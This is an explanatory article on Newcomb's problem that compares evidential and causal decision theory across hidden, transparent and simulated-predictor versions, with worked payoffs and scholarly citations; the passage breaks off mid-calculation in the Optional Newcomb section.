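# Newcomb's problem when the prediction is hidden, visible, or the reason the agent exists

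## What is Newcomb's problem, and what can the agent know about the prediction?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose under uncertainty. The agent faces two boxes. Box A holds $1,000, and Box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only Box B (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A reliable predictor has already forecast the agent's choice. It put the million in Box B if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing.

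The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960, according to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it at a party from David Kruskal, a Princeton mathematician and friend of both men. Nozick later called it "the most consequential party I have attended", according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). He wrote about the puzzle in his dissertation and in 1969 published "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", the first discussion of it in print. He returned to it in 1974 and 1993, according to Schmidtz and Wright's *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008).

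Nozick tried the problem on friends and students. Nearly all of them found the answer obvious, but they split almost evenly over what it was, and each half thought the other was "just being silly" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*). Professional philosophers still disagree. In a 2020 poll, 1,071 of them felt familiar enough with the problem to answer, and 39 percent accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31 percent towards one, and 31 percent gave some other reply (PhilPapers' *Survey Results*). The 48 decision theorists in that poll were less divided, with 73 percent favouring two boxes and 21 percent one (*2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*).

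### The set-up in detail

Small changes to the story can change the answer. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) specifies the details more fully than most accounts. The predictor first examines the agent, and may also know some of its history. It then makes its prediction and fills the boxes, after which nobody can change the contents. The agent deliberates only after that, with ample time and complete freedom to abandon its earlier views. If its main deliberation came earlier, its thinking could causally influence the prediction, and much of the puzzle would disappear. The agent plays only once, so it has no reputation to protect. It cares only about the money, and values every dollar equally.

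The predictor is part of the physical world. It does not see the future, and nothing the agent does now changes what the predictor has already done.

The agent knows all of this, as well as the predictor's accuracy, R, which is the probability that the forecast is correct given the agent's choice. For simplicity, R is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. The agent does not know the forecast itself, so this standard problem is the hidden version. Neal adds a requirement that other writers often leave unstated: nothing else the agent knows, such as its home town, its headache or the choice it currently leans toward, should change the probability that the forecast matches its choice. If the agent believes it is a rare exception whose choice the predictor cannot predict, it faces a different problem.

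The payoffs are these:

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take Box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### Two ways of working out what an act is worth

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by their expected value conditional on the agent's performing them. For an act a and the possible states of the world s,

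V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

Here P(s | a) is the probability of state s given that the agent does a, u(a, s) is the value of the outcome, and Σ sums over all the states. An act scores higher if doing it would be evidence that the world is in a good state.

Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act brings about. Robert Stalnaker sketched a formula for it in 1972, in a letter that appeared in print as Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*. In place of the probability of s given a, he used the probability of the conditional "if I were to do a, s would obtain". Other philosophers built the same idea differently. The version that David Lewis published in 1981, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* presents it, is

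U(a) = Σ P(k) × u(a, k)

where each k is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend on its present act. In Newcomb's problem only two such hypotheses matter: the million is in Box B whatever the agent does, or it is absent whatever the agent does. No act appears after a bar in P(k), and the whole quarrel comes down to that omission. A statistician would recognise it as the gap between association and effect. In the notation of Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, an EDT agent maximises E(U | A = a), the average result among those who in fact choose a, and a CDT agent maximises E(U(a)), the average result if something from outside set everyone's act to a.

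Take an accuracy of 0.9. By EDT,

V(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(two boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

and one-boxing wins by a wide margin. For CDT, let p be the probability, whatever it may be, that Box B is full. Then

U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

U(two boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing has an expected payoff exactly $1,000 higher for every value of p, regardless of R. If the agent thinks Box B is as likely to be full as empty, the expected payoff is $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing. If the agent thinks the chance that it holds the million is 1 in 10, the figures are $100,000 and $101,000.

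A CDT agent that has decided to take both boxes should conclude that Box B is probably empty. Stalnaker accepted this, writing that after making the rational choice, it is also rational to bet that one will not get the million. He saw no reason for regret, because a different choice would have changed the fair odds on that bet but not what was in the box.

The accuracy at which the two theories part follows from the EDT sums. One-boxing has the higher value when

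R × 1,000,000 > (1 − R) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

which gives 2R × 1,000,000 > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005. A predictor barely better than a coin is enough. The threshold depends on the ratio of the two prizes. If Box A held $100,000, a tenth of the million, it would rise to 0.55.

Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor's accuracy were 0.6, although EDT favors one-boxing there, with an expected $600,000 against $401,000. He held it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be right. Neal, also a two-boxer, expects that many people would still one-box at 0.6. No good experiment settles which of them is right. The closest one Neal discusses is a 1992 experiment by Shafir and Tversky, in which 65 percent of 40 participants took one box. They had been told that a computer program had predicted earlier players' choices well, and that 92 percent of the one-boxers had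 found the larger prize in Box B, against 17 percent of the two-boxers. But the program did not exist, the stakes were about a dollar, and the claimed accuracy was far above 0.6. Most recent authors who need a number for the predictor's accuracy pick something near 0.9.

At the other extreme, some theorists hold that a perfect predictor would end the argument, because the agent would be choosing between a million and a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this, following Howard Sobel. On this view, the one-boxer is certain to get the million but would still have done better by taking both boxes. Neal does not consider perfect predictors, because he cannot see how an agent could ever be sure that a predictor was perfect.

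### The case for each answer

Two-boxers argue from dominance. One act dominates another if it does better in every state of the world, and two-boxers hold that an agent should never choose a dominated act when its choice cannot affect the state. If Box B is full, taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 and taking Box B alone brings $1,000,000. If Box B is empty, taking both brings $1,000 and taking Box B alone brings nothing. Taking both boxes brings $1,000 more in either case, so the agent does not need to know whether Box B is full.

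*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with a friend who helped to prepare the boxes, knows what is in them, and will signal which choice would leave the agent better off. She signals "both" whether Box B is empty or full, so the agent can follow her advice without looking at the signal, or even having such a friend. On this view, one-boxing means rejecting what the agent already knows any fully informed adviser would recommend. Lewis accused the non-causal theory of recommending "managing the news", which means acting so as to receive good news about matters beyond one's control. Stalnaker wrote that only an ostrich would count such evidence as a reason to act.

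One-boxers argue from the predictor's record. In Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), the agent has watched a thousand earlier games in which the predictor never erred. Everyone who took both boxes left with a thousand dollars, and everyone who took only Box B left with a million. The agent wants only money. If rationality means serving one's goals given one's beliefs, someone who constructs an elaborate proof that the poorer group chose better seems to be outwitting themselves. One-boxers therefore taunt two-boxers by asking why they aren't rich if they are so smart, and Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* takes its title from that taunt.

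Lewis, who was a two-boxer, replied that two-boxers never had a choice about having a million. When they came to choose, no million was available, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". The textbook compares this to air travel: people in business class are richer on average than people in economy, but buying the more expensive ticket doesn't make anyone rich. *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* objects that the predictor is not rewarding a foolish way of thinking. A being that paid only those who choose the alphabetically last option, and only if they choose it for that reason, would be rewarding a quirk of reasoning, but Newcomb's predictor pays anyone it expects to take only Box B, whatever their reasons. This rebuts the charge of arbitrary favour but doesn't address the two-boxer's main claim, which is about what is already in the box when the agent chooses.

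Repeating the game does not settle the dispute either. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents it as a conversation between Erica, who one-boxed, and Chloe, who two-boxed, with a predictor that is 90 percent reliable. Erica argues that over many rounds she would average $900,000 and Chloe $101,000. Chloe accepts both figures but rejects the comparison, because far more money would be in front of Erica in her rounds than in front of Chloe in hers. If both had the same opportunities, two-boxing would earn more. In Chloe's rounds, Box B is full one time in ten, so one-boxing would average $100,000 against her $101,000. In Erica's rounds, it is full nine times in ten, so two-boxing would average $901,000 against her $900,000. They agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether a fair comparison lets the contents of Box B vary with the choice or holds them fixed.

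Lewis also argued that the dispute is a standoff. Two-boxers would like everyone to grant that a good enough predictor could enrich the irrational, whatever rationality turns out to be. A one-boxer who judges by EDT can consistently refuse. Suppose a predictor announces that it will leave the million only for agents it expects to make the choice that is irrational by EDT's standard. If that choice is one-boxing, then one-boxing becomes strong evidence of a million and two-boxing strong evidence of an empty box, so one-boxing is rational by EDT after all. If it is two-boxing, then two-boxing becomes strong evidence of $1,001,000, so two-boxing is rational by EDT. The two choices can't tie either, because then neither would be irrational, the predictor would never leave the million, and two-boxing would be better by $1,000. Since no predictor could carry out this plan, the one-boxer can consistently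 treat the one-boxers' millions as a sign of rationality, and a two-boxer can still deny that they are.

There is less disagreement about an agent that can bind itself to a choice before the examination, so that it cannot reconsider later. Yudkowsky observes that a CDT agent has good reason to bind itself to one-boxing, because doing so would cause the predictor to fill Box B. Causal theorists can accept this and still maintain that an agent that has not bound itself should take both boxes.

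### Four states of knowledge

The calculations so far assume that the agent knows R but nothing else about how the forecast was made. Under this assumption, the probability that Box B is full is R if the agent one-boxes and 1 − R if it two-boxes. EDT favours one-boxing only while the gap between these probabilities exceeds 0.001, the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger, and further knowledge about the forecast can close that gap.

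Knowing the predictor's method can be enough. Neal describes a predictor that sorts people into two categories by outward traits. In the larger category, which holds four fifths of the population, 5 percent of people one-box. In the smaller, 55 percent do. The predictor always forecasts one-boxing for the smaller category, and for the larger it forecasts one-boxing at random with probability 0.139. It is right 77 percent of the time for both one-boxers and two-boxers. A participant who knows only that figure would use the EDT formula to calculate an expected payoff of $770,000 for taking one box and $231,000 for taking two.

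If she learns that she belongs to the larger category, and how the predictor treats it, the chance that Box B is full is 0.139 whichever way she chooses. Taking one box then has an expected value of $139,000 and taking both has an expected value of $140,000, so EDT and CDT both favor taking both. The predictor is as accurate across the population as before, but her own choice is no longer evidence about what is in the box. Neal concludes that she knows too much to be facing Newcomb's problem. A participant who knew only that the predictor uses categories, and could not work out her own forecast, might still be facing it.

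Ordinary background knowledge can have the same effect. Neal takes an example from a game-show story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can infer that Box B is empty before she begins to deliberate.

In the transparent version, the agent sees the contents of both boxes before it chooses, so it doesn't have to infer the prediction. In the creator version, the maker created the agent only because the maker expected it to choose in a certain way, so the agent can infer the prediction from its own existence, without seeing inside the boxes.

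Once the agent knows the forecast, however it found out, CDT and EDT agree, but policy-based theories disagree with both. These theories judge an act by the decision procedure behind it or by the policy it belongs to, where a policy is a rule that assigns an act to each thing the agent might observe. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory is an early example. *Newcomb's Problem*, an article on the Alignment Forum, states the principle of one family of these theories, which is that an agent should decide as though choosing the output of its own decision algorithm, which the predictor's forecast and the agent's act both reflect.

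## When the prediction is hidden, may the agent assume that its choice was expected?

EDT favours one-boxing because Box B is more likely to be full if the agent takes one box than if it takes two. The choice does not affect the box's contents, but the two are correlated because the predictor has already examined something about the agent that also shapes its decision. An agent that learns what it has chosen therefore learns a little about what the predictor saw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates such a link with "psychological twins", two players who know that they think alike and must each decide, without contact, whether to cooperate. One twin's cooperation is good evidence that the other cooperates too, although it has no effect on the other's choice.

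The evidence can be strong. Suppose that 100 people face Neal's two-category predictor. Of the 80 in the larger category, 4 one-box and 76 two-box. Of the 20 in the smaller category, 11 one-box and 9 two-box. The predictor predicts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a randomly chosen 13.9 percent of the larger one.

A participant may not know her own category, perhaps because it depends on brain volume or a gene. Before she chooses, the chance that she belongs to the smaller category is 20 percent. If she takes one box, she joins a group of 15 people, 11 of whom are from the smaller category, so the chance rises to 73 percent. If she takes both, she joins a group of 85, only 9 of whom are from the smaller category, so the chance falls to about 11 percent. Everyone in the smaller category finds the million in Box B, so her choice is evidence about whether the box is full.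 The chance that it is full is 77 percent if she takes one box and 23 percent if she takes both.

### What the agent may know

This participant could rely on the predictor's general record because she had nothing more specific to go on. That is what Neal's requirement about the agent's other knowledge secures, and a formula makes it exact. Let C be the event that the prediction is correct, and let K be everything else the participant knows, including her own history and how her deliberation is going. The condition is

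P(C | one box, K) = P(C | two boxes, K) = R

A predictor's good record alone does not justify the agent in assuming that its choice was expected. An observer of many games may find that the predictor is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, but a particular participant may know something about herself that makes this figure useless to her.

Neal calculated what participants should believe about a predictor that uses two categories and has an accuracy of 0.7. The table gives some of his cases, with dollar values from the EDT formula. The bottom row applies his general result to a predictor that forecasts one-boxing for the agent's category 30 percent of the time.

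| What the participant knows | Chance the prediction is right if she takes one box | Chance it is right if she takes both | EDT value of one box | EDT value of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not her own category | 0.700 | 0.700 | $700,000 | $301,000 |
| That her category holds 20 percent of people, but not how they tend to choose | 0.631 | 0.631 | $631,000 | $370,000 |
| The same, but she expects two-boxing to be the commoner choice, especially in the other category | 0.769 | 0.287 | $769,000 | $714,000 |
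| Her category, and that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for it 30 percent of the time | 0.300 | 0.700 | $300,000 | $301,000 |

In the bottom row, her choice is no longer evidence about Box B, which has a 30 percent chance of being full whatever she does. The two middle rows also violate the condition, but one-boxing still has the higher evidential value in both. EDT favors one-boxing as long as the two accuracies add up to more than 1.001, so a participant can seriously doubt how well the predictor understands people like her and still have an evidential reason to take one box.

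Private knowledge is the hardest kind to control. A participant may think of an argument for taking both boxes that seems unusually clever to her, and conclude that a predictor relying on her height and schooling could not have foreseen it. It is easier for her to believe that she is an exception if the predictor is right 90 percent of the time than if it is right 99.99 percent of the time. Neal suggests that the predictor could keep its categories secret, or make them so narrow that her unusual traits are common within them. He concedes that only experience could show whether a real game would meet the condition, but argues that for his purposes it is enough if people can easily imagine one that does.

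The game-show story about the philosophy student, from *The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger, 2019), also breaks the condition, though apparently not intentionally. The oracle, Cassandra, is right 99 percent of the time. A single parent plays first, takes one box and wins the million, while the student's classmates scoff. The student then takes both boxes, finds $1,000, and mutters that she would have had nothing if she had taken only one.

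The story makes fun of two-boxers, but the student is right. Cassandra's only question, about the student's studies, had already revealed that Box B was empty, so EDT and CDT agree that the student should take both boxes. Neal tries to repair the story by making her a former military intelligence officer who has just started the course and does not know how her fellow students choose. If she thinks of herself as a typical student, her choice is now evidence about theirs, and so about Cassandra's prediction. But if she thinks her previous career makes her different, the condition fails again, because Cassandra could be right about 99 percent of philosophy students and still be very bad at predicting former intelligence officers.

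An agent can also break the condition by leaving its choice to chance. In another of Neal's examples, half the participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor knows which group each participant is in but not how their randomising will turn out, so it predicts one-boxing for the 0.8 group and two-boxing for the 0.2 group. Out of 100 participants, on average 50 take one box, including 40 from the 0.8 group, and 50 take both, including 40 from the 0.2 group. The predictor's accuracy is therefore 0.8 for both one-boxers and two-boxers.

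A participant who has settled on a 0.8 chance of taking one box, however, can deduce that Box B is full. The prediction is then certainly right if she takes one box and certainly wrong if she takes two. Before she randomises, the predictor still has, for her, a 0.8 chance of being right (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0), and Neal considers weakening the condition to require only that. But under the weaker condition, her final act is no longer evidence about whether Box B is full.

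Nozick closed this gap by stipulating that the predictor leaves Box B empty for anyone who randomises. Neal finds that as arbitrary as penalising people who use logarithms while they deliberate. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has a gentler rule, under which an agent that will one-box with probability p finds the million with probability p. Its average winnings are then p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, so EDT recommends p = 1, while CDT still recommends p = 0. The drawback is that the predictor is right only half the time when p is one half.

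### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

Philosophers often test EDT on a medical case in which hardly anyone wants to act on the evidence. Susan enjoys smoking and is deciding whether to do it. She believes that smoking is harmless and is correlated with lung cancer only because a lesion that some people have tends to cause both. Neal knows of nobody who thinks she should abstain.

A simple application of EDT instead favors abstaining. Suppose that smoking is worth 10 to her and cancer is worth −1,000, and that 30 percent of smokers and 5 percent of non-smokers get cancer. Smoking then has a value of 10 − 300 = −290, and abstaining a value of −50. Under CDT, smoking is better by 10 however likely she is to have the lesion.

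Evidentialists usually reply with the tickle defence. The lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, so Susan can notice the craving (the "tickle") before she decides, and the craving is already evidence that she has the lesion. If 40 percent of people with the craving get cancer whether they smoke or not, smoking is worth 10 − 400 = −390 to her and abstaining is worth −400, so EDT now also recommends smoking.

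In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), Eells argued that the same holds in general. He believed that taking both boxes was correct and that EDT, properly applied, recommends it. He assumed that whatever the predictor relies on can influence a rational agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires. On this assumption, if she knows her beliefs and desires, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Eells and Sober later defended EDT without his original assumption about how a common cause relates to its effects.

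Lewis accepted the argument for fully rational agents but thought it left out too many people, such as those who can't tell how strong their desires are until they act. He saw no reason to deny them a decision theory. Neal objects that the lesion might work without any tickle. In his version, everybody wants to smoke, everybody knows that a trial of enforced smoking found no effect on cancer, and interviews show no difference in beliefs or desires between smokers and non-smokers. The lesion must then affect the rule people use to decide. Susan would feel nothing in advance, so her decision to smoke really would be bad news. Neal thinks she should smoke anyway, though EDT seems to advise against it.

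Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, calls such a lesion absurd. He argues that it would also have to promote smoking among people who had never heard of the correlation. EDT and CDT agree in their case, so the lesion could not work by affecting which theory they use. Neal answers that we can just as well imagine a world where everyone has heard of the correlation. Eells had objected that rational people all use the same rule. Neal replies that the long dispute over Newcomb's problem shows that many careful people must be using a wrong one. This reply is strongest in Newcomb's problem itself, because the set-up gives everyone the same beliefs about the game and the same desire for money, so one-boxers and two-boxers must differ in how they reason.

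Neal also offers an impersonal version of the problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everybody. It fills Box B if most people in the population would take one box and leaves it empty otherwise. Participants know only that the share of one-boxers is either 80 or 20 percent. A participant who starts with even odds and sees herself as typical should, after taking one box, put the chance that one-boxers are the majority at

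(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

According to EDT, one-boxing is therefore worth $800,000 to her and two-boxing $201,000. But within any one population, either everybody finds the million or nobody does, so the two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than their one-boxing neighbours. An evidentialist can reply that one-boxers are still richer on average across both possible populations. Neal thinks the comparison with neighbours is the one that matters, and that it also applies in the standard problem, where it is harder to see.

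Even if Eells's assumptions hold, the agent may not end up taking both boxes. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) explains why with a model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms. At first the agent is undecided and its choice is strong evidence about the box, so EDT favours one-boxing and the agent grows more confident that it will one-box. As it approaches certainty, though, its choice reveals less and less about the box. With the standard prizes, one-boxing loses its advantage once the choice changes the probability of a full box by only 0.001. Any further confidence in one-boxing would make two-boxing look better and push the agent back, so it stays almost sure that it will take one box. Only an agent that was nearly certain of two-boxing to begin with ends up certain of it.

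Huttegger sees no reason for the agent to stop thinking there. Its choice is still some evidence about the box, so it still has something to learn about itself. If it keeps examining its own attitudes, the difference falls below 0.001 and the agent moves towards taking both boxes. This process works only if the agent believes that its choice will depend only on its beliefs, its desires and the decision rule it accepts. Huttegger allows that the process can fail if the agent thinks the predictor understands how the agent makes decisions better than the agent does. An agent has good reason to think this when the predictor has a remarkable record.

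Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, objects that the defence depends on one act dominating the other, which is a special feature of Newcomb's problem. He imagines wanting popcorn at a cinema where it has almost certainly sold out. When there is popcorn, and only then, the word "popcorn" flashes on the screen too briefly to notice consciously, and he is nearly sure that he will go to the lobby if and only if the signal has influenced him. Going is therefore excellent evidence of popcorn, so by EDT he should go, whereas by CDT he should stay in his seat. As he becomes more certain that he will go, he becomes more certain that there is popcorn, until the choice itself adds no further evidence. Deliberation has then removed the evidential link, as Eells said it would, but only by convincing him that there is popcorn, which he had every reason to doubt.

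### "I am set to one-box, so I can take both"

A participant who finds that she is firmly set on taking only one box may also think she can get both sums. She reasons that an accurate predictor will have noticed her resolve, so the million is there, and nothing now prevents her from taking the other $1,000 as well.

A CDT agent would take both boxes even without the argument. It also can't keep believing that the million is in Box B, because its decision to take both boxes is evidence that Box B is empty.

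For EDT, the answer depends on what the predictor examined. Suppose it predicts only from which way people are leaning when it examines them. Of 200 people, 100 lean towards one box and 100 towards two, and 20 of those leaning towards one box switch at the last moment. The predictor is right about 180 people, or 90 percent, and each of the 20 switchers collects $1,001,000. A participant who knew how the predictor worked and leaned towards one box could infer that Box B was full, and EDT would tell her to take both. But she would not be facing Newcomb's problem, because she could work out what was in the box before choosing. The predictor would also become less accurate if more people switched, and if all 100 did, it would be right only half the time.

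Ahmed suspects that the subjects in Shafir and Tversky's experiment believed the computer program was detecting their initial inclinations. Neal agrees that if they believed this, taking both boxes was the right choice under EDT, but sees little reason to think that they did.

The participant cannot exploit a predictor that is good at forecasting final choices in this way. Her current leaning is part of what she knows, so under Neal's condition it makes no difference to the predictor's accuracy. If R is 0.9 and she leans towards one box but takes both, the chance that Box B is full is 0.1. EDT therefore still favours taking one box, which has an expected value of $900,000, compared with $101,000 for taking both. She was wrong to infer from her leaning that Box B held the million, because the predictor was forecasting her final choice. People who are convinced by the argument for switching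 to both boxes are two-boxers, so an accurate predictor will usually have left Box B empty for them.

Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard form of EDT, for a time defended a revised theory that used similar reasoning. He separated the final decision from the act that carries it out, and required a choice to be ratifiable. *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) informally describes a ratifiable choice as one that "is optimal if chosen". Suppose that the decision carries all the evidence about the box and the act adds none. Given a decision to one-box, Box B has a 0.9 chance of being full whichever act follows, so taking both boxes has an expected value of $901,000 and taking one has an expected value of $900,000. One-boxing is therefore not ratifiable, because an agent who had decided on it would expect to do better by taking both. Given a decision to two-box, the chance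 is 0.1, and taking both is still better, at $101,000 compared with $100,000, so only two-boxing is ratifiable.

According to Sobel, Jeffrey had given up the rule by 1983. Bas van Fraassen had suggested a prisoner's dilemma in which whatever makes one prisoner depart from his decision probably makes the other do the same, so each man's act is still evidence of the other's, even after he has decided. The equivalent in Newcomb's problem is a predictor that foresees slips of the hand as well as decisions. Taking both boxes by mistake would then still be a sign that Box B was empty, and one-boxing would be ratifiable. Sobel considers such linked slips far-fetched but possible, and thinks his own popcorn case is a better objection to the rule.

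Viger and colleagues use a golf analogy to attack the argument from the one-boxer's side. The ball has already left the club when the follow-through begins, so a golfer with a sore shoulder might decide to swing hard and then stop. If the ball is flying well, she loses nothing by stopping, and if it isn't, following through won't help. But she will hit one bad shot after another, because a swing that will stop short is already different when it hits the ball. On their view, a rational person's psychology links the interview to the choice in the same way. If a one-boxer who won the million had been someone who took both boxes, the million-dollar box would have been empty.

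The analogy explains why planning to switch fails against a good predictor. It doesn't show that switching would be a mistake for someone who had been set on one box, and a two-boxer will say that the participant, unlike the golfer, is free to stop halfway. *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* (Burgess, 2012) compares the situation to the toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire will pay someone a fortune for intending tonight to drink a toxin tomorrow, whether or not they drink it. The toxin would make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. Burgess argues that in both problems one can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it.

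### An agent that can run the predictor's program

So far the agent has had to infer the prediction from facts about itself. Suppose instead that the predictor is a computer program, and the agent has a copy and enough computing power to run it. Box B stays closed, but the agent can calculate what is inside. Gary Drescher described this problem, called "agent simulates predictor", and Vladimir Slepnev published a formal model of it in 2011.

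The predictor here has less computing power than the agent, so it can't simulate the agent in detail and relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions. The agent evaluates each act by supposing that its decision procedure produces that act, which ordinarily leads it to one-box. Here, the agent's extra computing power leads it to two-box instead, in four steps.

1. The agent runs the predictor's program and learns the forecast.
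2. The forecast now has a probability of 1 for the agent. Supposing that it will take one box, or both, can't change that, because anything with a probability of 1 keeps it whatever else the agent supposes.
3. If the forecast was one-boxing, taking both brings $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it was two-boxing, taking both brings $1,000 instead of nothing. The agent takes both.
4. The predictor can foresee this without simulating anything, since the third step has the same result for either forecast. It forecasts two-boxing and leaves Box B empty.

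An agent too slow to complete the first step would still treat the prediction as depending on its decision. It would take one box and get $1 million, so the faster agent's extra power costs it $999,000.

Slepnev also devised a game in which a human can exploit this weakness. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes it from a 2015 paper by Soares and Fallenstein. A human and an agent that can fully simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the amount they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. A human who expects the agent to simulate them and make the best reply can write 9. The agent foresees the 9, and its best reply is 1.

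*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives two proofs which show that more computing power is only part of the trouble. Both players reason by searching for mathematical proofs. One uses the standard axioms of arithmetic and can search without limit. The other can search only for proofs up to a certain length, but it uses the stronger axioms of set theory, from which it can prove that everything the arithmetic axioms prove is true.

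In the first case, the agent has stronger axioms than the predictor. The agent can prove that it will one-box if and only if the predictor can find a proof that it will. It can therefore prove that one-boxing brings $1,000,000. It finds no proof of anything better, so it takes one box. The predictor finds a proof that the agent will one-box, and Box B is full.

Suppose instead that the predictor has the stronger axioms. Its search is limited, so the agent can trace all of it and establish what the forecast is. The agent finds that taking both boxes pays more whatever the forecast is. The predictor proves in advance that the agent will take both, so it leaves Box B empty. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second Level Oracles* sets up the same two cases for players that consult idealised oracles. The losing agent can compute everything the predictor does, but its axioms don't let it prove that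 the predictor's reasoning is sound. A commenter on the original proofs suggests that such an agent might be right to two-box, since it has no guarantee that the predictor reasons consistently.

One proposed remedy is for the agent to fix a policy before it does the computation. Abram Demski argued for this in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, one of the posts in LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* collection. After a little reasoning, the agent doesn't yet know the forecast, so it can still see that the forecast depends on the policy it adopts. If it adopts a policy of taking one box whatever the computation shows, the predictor can work that out and fill Box B, and the agent gets $1,000,000 instead of the $1,000 it would get with a policy of always taking both. It therefore adopts the one-box policy, and can then run the predictor's program without harm as long as it sticks to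 that policy.

It is hard to say when the agent should choose its policy. If it chooses too early, it may not have reasoned enough to tell good policies from bad ones, and if it waits too long, it may already have worked out the prediction. A CDT agent would also object that if the predictor has already finished, adopting a one-boxing policy now has no effect on Box B and only gives up $1,000. An agent that does follow the policy must take one box even after it has worked out that the million is there. Updateless theories require the same of an agent that can see the million.

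## Should the agent want to learn the prediction before choosing?

EDT and CDT agree that an agent that knows the prediction should take both boxes. Two-boxers use this agreement to argue that the agent should also take both when the prediction is hidden, since it would take both whether it learned that Box B was full or that it was empty.

This argument relies on the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage stated in 1954. Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir restate it in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*. If someone would prefer x to y after learning that an event occurred, and also after learning that it did not, they should prefer x to y without knowing whether it occurred. An evidentialist may not be persuaded by the dominance argument, which compares payoffs. The sure-thing argument is more awkward for EDT because it starts from preferences that an evidentialist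 admits to having.

The principle can't hold for every event, though. A student who is going to pass an exam would rather spend the evening at the cinema than study, and so would a student who is going to fail. It doesn't follow that nobody should study, because studying makes passing more likely. Causal theorists therefore apply the principle only to events that the act cannot influence, such as the contents of Box B. Evidentialists apply it only to events that are equally probable whichever act the agent performs, which excludes the contents of Box B.

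With an accuracy of 0.99, EDT values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000. Two-boxing adds $1,000 whether Box B is full or empty, but EDT gives these two cases different probabilities for each act. Once the agent knows what is in the box, the probabilities are the same for both acts, and only the extra $1,000 separates them. So an EDT agent can prefer one box before it learns the prediction and both boxes afterwards without miscalculating. But it has to accept that its choice depends on whether it has learned the prediction, even when it knows that either prediction would lead it to take both boxes.

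### A genetic test

In *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem* (2010), John Pollock held that the usual arguments for both answers are incomplete, and that examining how the predictor makes its forecast supports a form of CDT. In his version of the problem, a genetic test reveals what was predicted. The participant can see the result for free or, in another variant, for $500.

A causal theorist would take both boxes whatever the result, so the free test wouldn't change her choice and the other one would waste $500. If a one-boxer would also take both boxes after either result, it seems odd for her to leave $1,000 behind merely because she hasn't looked.

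Arif Ahmed replied in 2014 that the participant faces different problems before and after she learns the test result. Before she learns it, her choice is evidence about her genes, and so about Box B. Afterward, her choice adds nothing to the evidence she already has. On this view, her later preference for taking both boxes is correct for the later problem but doesn't determine what she should choose in the earlier one.

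Some invented numbers show how much the difference matters to an EDT agent. Suppose that half of all people have the genes that lead the predictor to expect one-boxing, that its forecast is right 99 percent of the time for people who skip the test, and that wanting the test is no sign of having either kind of gene. A participant who takes the free test will then take both boxes, which is worth

0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

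to her in advance, or $500,500 if the test costs $500. Skipping the test and taking one box is worth $990,000. By EDT she should refuse the test even when it is free.

Ahmed's reply therefore shows that EDT is not inconsistent, but an EDT agent still has an unusual attitude to information. Free information normally can't make a decision worse in expectation, because the agent can ignore it and act as she would have without it. An EDT agent that has seen the prediction can't do this, because one-boxing was attractive as a sign that Box B was full, and once the agent knows whether the box is full, one-boxing is no longer evidence either way.

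### Paying a dollar not to know

*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) describes a game called Optional Newcomb, in which the agent must pay to stay ignorant. At the first stage, the experimenters say they will reveal whether the million is in Box B unless the agent gives them $1. At the second stage, the agent takes one box or two. The predictor has already forecast both decisions and is reliable about each. It put the million in Box B if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty.

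Suppose that the accuracy is 0.99 and that the agent knows it will follow EDT at both stages. If it pays, Box B stays closed, its choice is still evidence about the contents, and it will take one box. Paying is therefore worth

0.99 × $1,000,000 − $1 = $989,999

If it keeps the dollar, it will see what is in Box B and take both boxes either way. The predictor has very probably foreseen this and left the box empty, so keeping the dollar is worth

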